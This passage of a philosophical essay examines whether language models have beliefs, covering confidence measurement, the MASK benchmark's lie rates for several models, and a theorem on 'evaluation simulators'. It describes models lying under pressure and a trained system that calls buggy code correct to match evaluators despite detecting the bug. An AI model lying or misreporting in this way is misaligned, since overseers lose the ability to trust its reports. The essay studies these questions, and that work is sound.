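Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers generally mean it literally when they describe a model as 80% confident. If so, we can't avoid the dispute by treating such descriptions as loose talk. Researchers discuss a model's confidence in claims about the world, not just about which word comes next, so the phrase isn't merely shorthand for next-token probabilities. Many of them also seem to mean more than that we can get useful probabilities out of the model, because they say they want models to be honest about their own confidence and worry that a model might merely imitate someone whose confidence is well judged. That worry makes sense only if the model could have a confidence of its own that differs from what it reports.

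If Keeling and Street are right, these statements describe a state of the model, and they are false if it has no such state. Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have degrees of confidence but consider the evidence inconclusive. They also doubt that the three usual ways of measuring confidence would work even if it existed:

1. Researchers can ask the model how confident it is. But software picks the tokens of its answer partly at random, so the number it gives is one of several it might have given.
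2. They can ask a question many times and count the answers. If a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* 95 times out of 100, they infer that it is about 95% confident.
3. They can look at the probability that the model gives to the token "Yes" when asked whether Fincher directed the film.

The second method depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly the software favours the most likely tokens. Suppose "Yes" has a raw score of 2, "No" has a score of 1, and no other answer is possible. At a temperature of 1, the model answers "Yes" 73% of the time. At 0.5 this rises to 88%, and at 2 it falls to 62%. It is implausible that a user makes the model more confident by lowering the temperature. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, the value usually used in training, and letting the software choose among all the tokens. Even then, they say,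 nobody has explained why the share of "Yes" answers should match the model's confidence.

The third method's results depend on wording. Besides "Yes", a model can agree by answering "yes", "sure" or "absolutely", so researchers would have to add up the probabilities of all such tokens. The model may also give some probability to "probably", and it is unclear how to combine a 70% chance of answering "Yes" with a 12% chance of answering "probably". Rewording the question changes the figures too.

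Smolin and Wilder's approach answers some of these doubts. They used a temperature of 1 and treated every answer as a noisy sign of z, not as the belief itself. They also give a reason to trust what capable models report. In the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Because such a report predicts what the model will decide elsewhere, it is hard to dismiss as a random number.

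Keeling and Street say that researchers use "a model's confidence" to mean a psychologically real state that helps to cause its behaviour, not a number that economists work out from its choices. Smolin and Wilder infer z from choices and reports, which leaves a gap between z and confidence in this sense. An interpretationist can say that there is nothing more to having the belief than z captures. Someone who takes confidence to be a cause also needs evidence from inside the model, which probes and interventions might provide.

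### Counting a changed answer as a lie

Some researchers already score models as though the dispute were settled. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) set out to measure whether models lie. They define lying as stating something one doesn't believe in order to make someone else believe it, so they first needed to know what each model believed.

The test uses about 1,500 situations that give a model a reason to say something false. Some involve continuing a draft that contains a falsehood, or producing disinformation. Each situation is paired with a claim that has a known answer, such as whether the poverty rate in the United States was above 5% in 2020. The model responds once to the situation. In separate conversations, it answers a neutral question about the claim three times, plus two related questions if the claim has a yes or no answer. If these neutral answers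 agree, they count as its belief. Another language model then identifies what each response says about the claim, and a program compares the results. The response under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the belief, but not if it avoids the question or if the neutral answers disagree with one another.

| Model | Share of situations in which it lied |
|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5% |
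| GPT-4o | 44.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% |

Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but tended to lie more. Later models do better. Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning switched on, scores 95.3% for honesty on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 private situations. The score is the share of situations in which a model doesn't lie, so it includes those where the model evades the question or has no clear belief. Scale Labs reports that these two outcomes together make up about 25% to 35% of responses.

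MASK therefore treats a model as lacking a definite belief only when its answers to neutral questions disagree. When those answers agree, the benchmark has no category for a model whose belief changes under pressure. Ren and colleagues define belief as what a model answers when nothing pushes it to lie, provided that its answers to related questions are consistent. This definition rules out the error reading before anyone looks at a response, because a contrary answer given under pressure can't count as what the model believes.

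They have a reason for the rule. They left out situations that might change what the model believes, such as those that mention new evidence for the false answer, and they avoided matters of opinion. In the remaining situations, the pressure gives a model a reason to state the false answer but no reason to believe it. We reason the same way about Joe, who denied at gunpoint that there was beer in his fridge.

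The torture exchange would fail both of these conditions, because it is about morality and the user offers arguments. The arguments are bad, but people do change their minds because of bad arguments. So even if MASK correctly classifies the contrary answers in its own tests as lies, we can't conclude that the chatbot lied on the fifth turn.

Agreement among the neutral answers doesn't justify the rule by itself either. Ren and colleagues ask related questions only in the neutral setting, and the model responds to the pressured situation only once. Their results leave open that its answers under pressure might be just as consistent, as the assistant's were in Ruth's chat. It would be fairer to ask the related questions in both settings. If the answers were consistent within each setting, we would need another reason to call one set the belief and the other the lie.

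One such reason might be that the model later admits that its answer was false. Ren and colleagues took GPT-4o's responses to the pressured situations and added a question meant to lift the pressure, for instance by taking the model out of its role. Excluding evasive responses, GPT-4o's account of its earlier answer matched the benchmark's verdict in 83.6% of cases. This counts against the error reading, since a model that had come to believe the falsehood should have stood by it. But the follow-up question is itself a more neutral context, so someone who doubts that neutral answers deserve special authority will also doubt the answer to it.

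No prompt is completely neutral, because even a plain question goes to an assistant that developers have trained to give answers people like. If the model gives the answer that raters preferred when asked plainly, and the answer that the user prefers when pressured, it may be complying with raters in the first case and the user in the second. We can still have practical reasons to favour the answer to the plain question. It shows what the model will say to most people who simply want to know, and it is the best guide to whether a company's chatbot is misleading its customers. But these reasons show only that the answer matters for certain purposes, which a contextualist about belief could accept.

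### A belief that nobody can train a model to report

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a large class of training methods can't guarantee that a model will report what it believes, even if its beliefs are perfectly definite. A realist therefore can't count on these methods to get around the choice of context.

They describe an AI system's beliefs as a model of how things in the world cause one another, with a probability for every possible state. An answer is honest if it gives the value the system considers most probable, and truthful if it gives the actual value. A referee who trusts a mistaken linesman and calls a player offside is honest but not truthful.

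Developers can't see what a system believes, so they can't reward honesty directly. They can reward answers that they judge to be true. If they train systems to say whether code is correct, using only code that their engineers can judge without error, one system might learn to report its own best guess and another to predict what the engineers would say. Both would give the same answers on the training examples, so both would get full reward. But if a program has a bug too subtle for any engineer to spot, the honest system will report it, while the other will call the program correct, even though it may have detected the bug too.

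Friedl and colleagues call the second kind of system an evaluation simulator. Their theorem covers cases where the evaluators make no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. If the training method does not favor any of the systems that do equally well on the training examples, it may produce the simulator instead of the honest system. If the evaluators make mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict, then under further technical assumptions every system that performs as well as possible is a simulator, because predicting the mistakes earns more reward than honesty does.

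The simulator has a definite belief, but the engineers can't elicit it by rewarding answers. Failing to elicit a belief is therefore poor evidence that there is none. This holds even for an interpretationist, because the honest system and the simulator would behave differently. They would give different answers about the program, but the engineers couldn't tell which answer was honest without knowing whether the program had a bug.

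This problem could easily arise with moral questions, since developers can't check the answers against a measurement. They can only reward answers that their raters approve of. A chatbot that says torture is wrong because it believes so would do as well in training as one that says so because raters like to hear it. But the second might be quicker to change its answer for a user who wants to hear something else.

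But the theorem shows only that such training may go wrong, and it doesn't cover methods that reward a system for what its activations show. More importantly, Friedl and colleagues assume that the system has definite beliefs, so their proof can't be evidence that language models have any. They also assume that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and they ask what it would mean to answer honestly about something that has no counterpart in one's own picture of the world. If a chatbot's picture contains "what most people condemn" and "what this user condemns" but nothing that matches "wrong", its beliefs could be fully determinate and there might still be no fact about whether it believes that torture is wrong.
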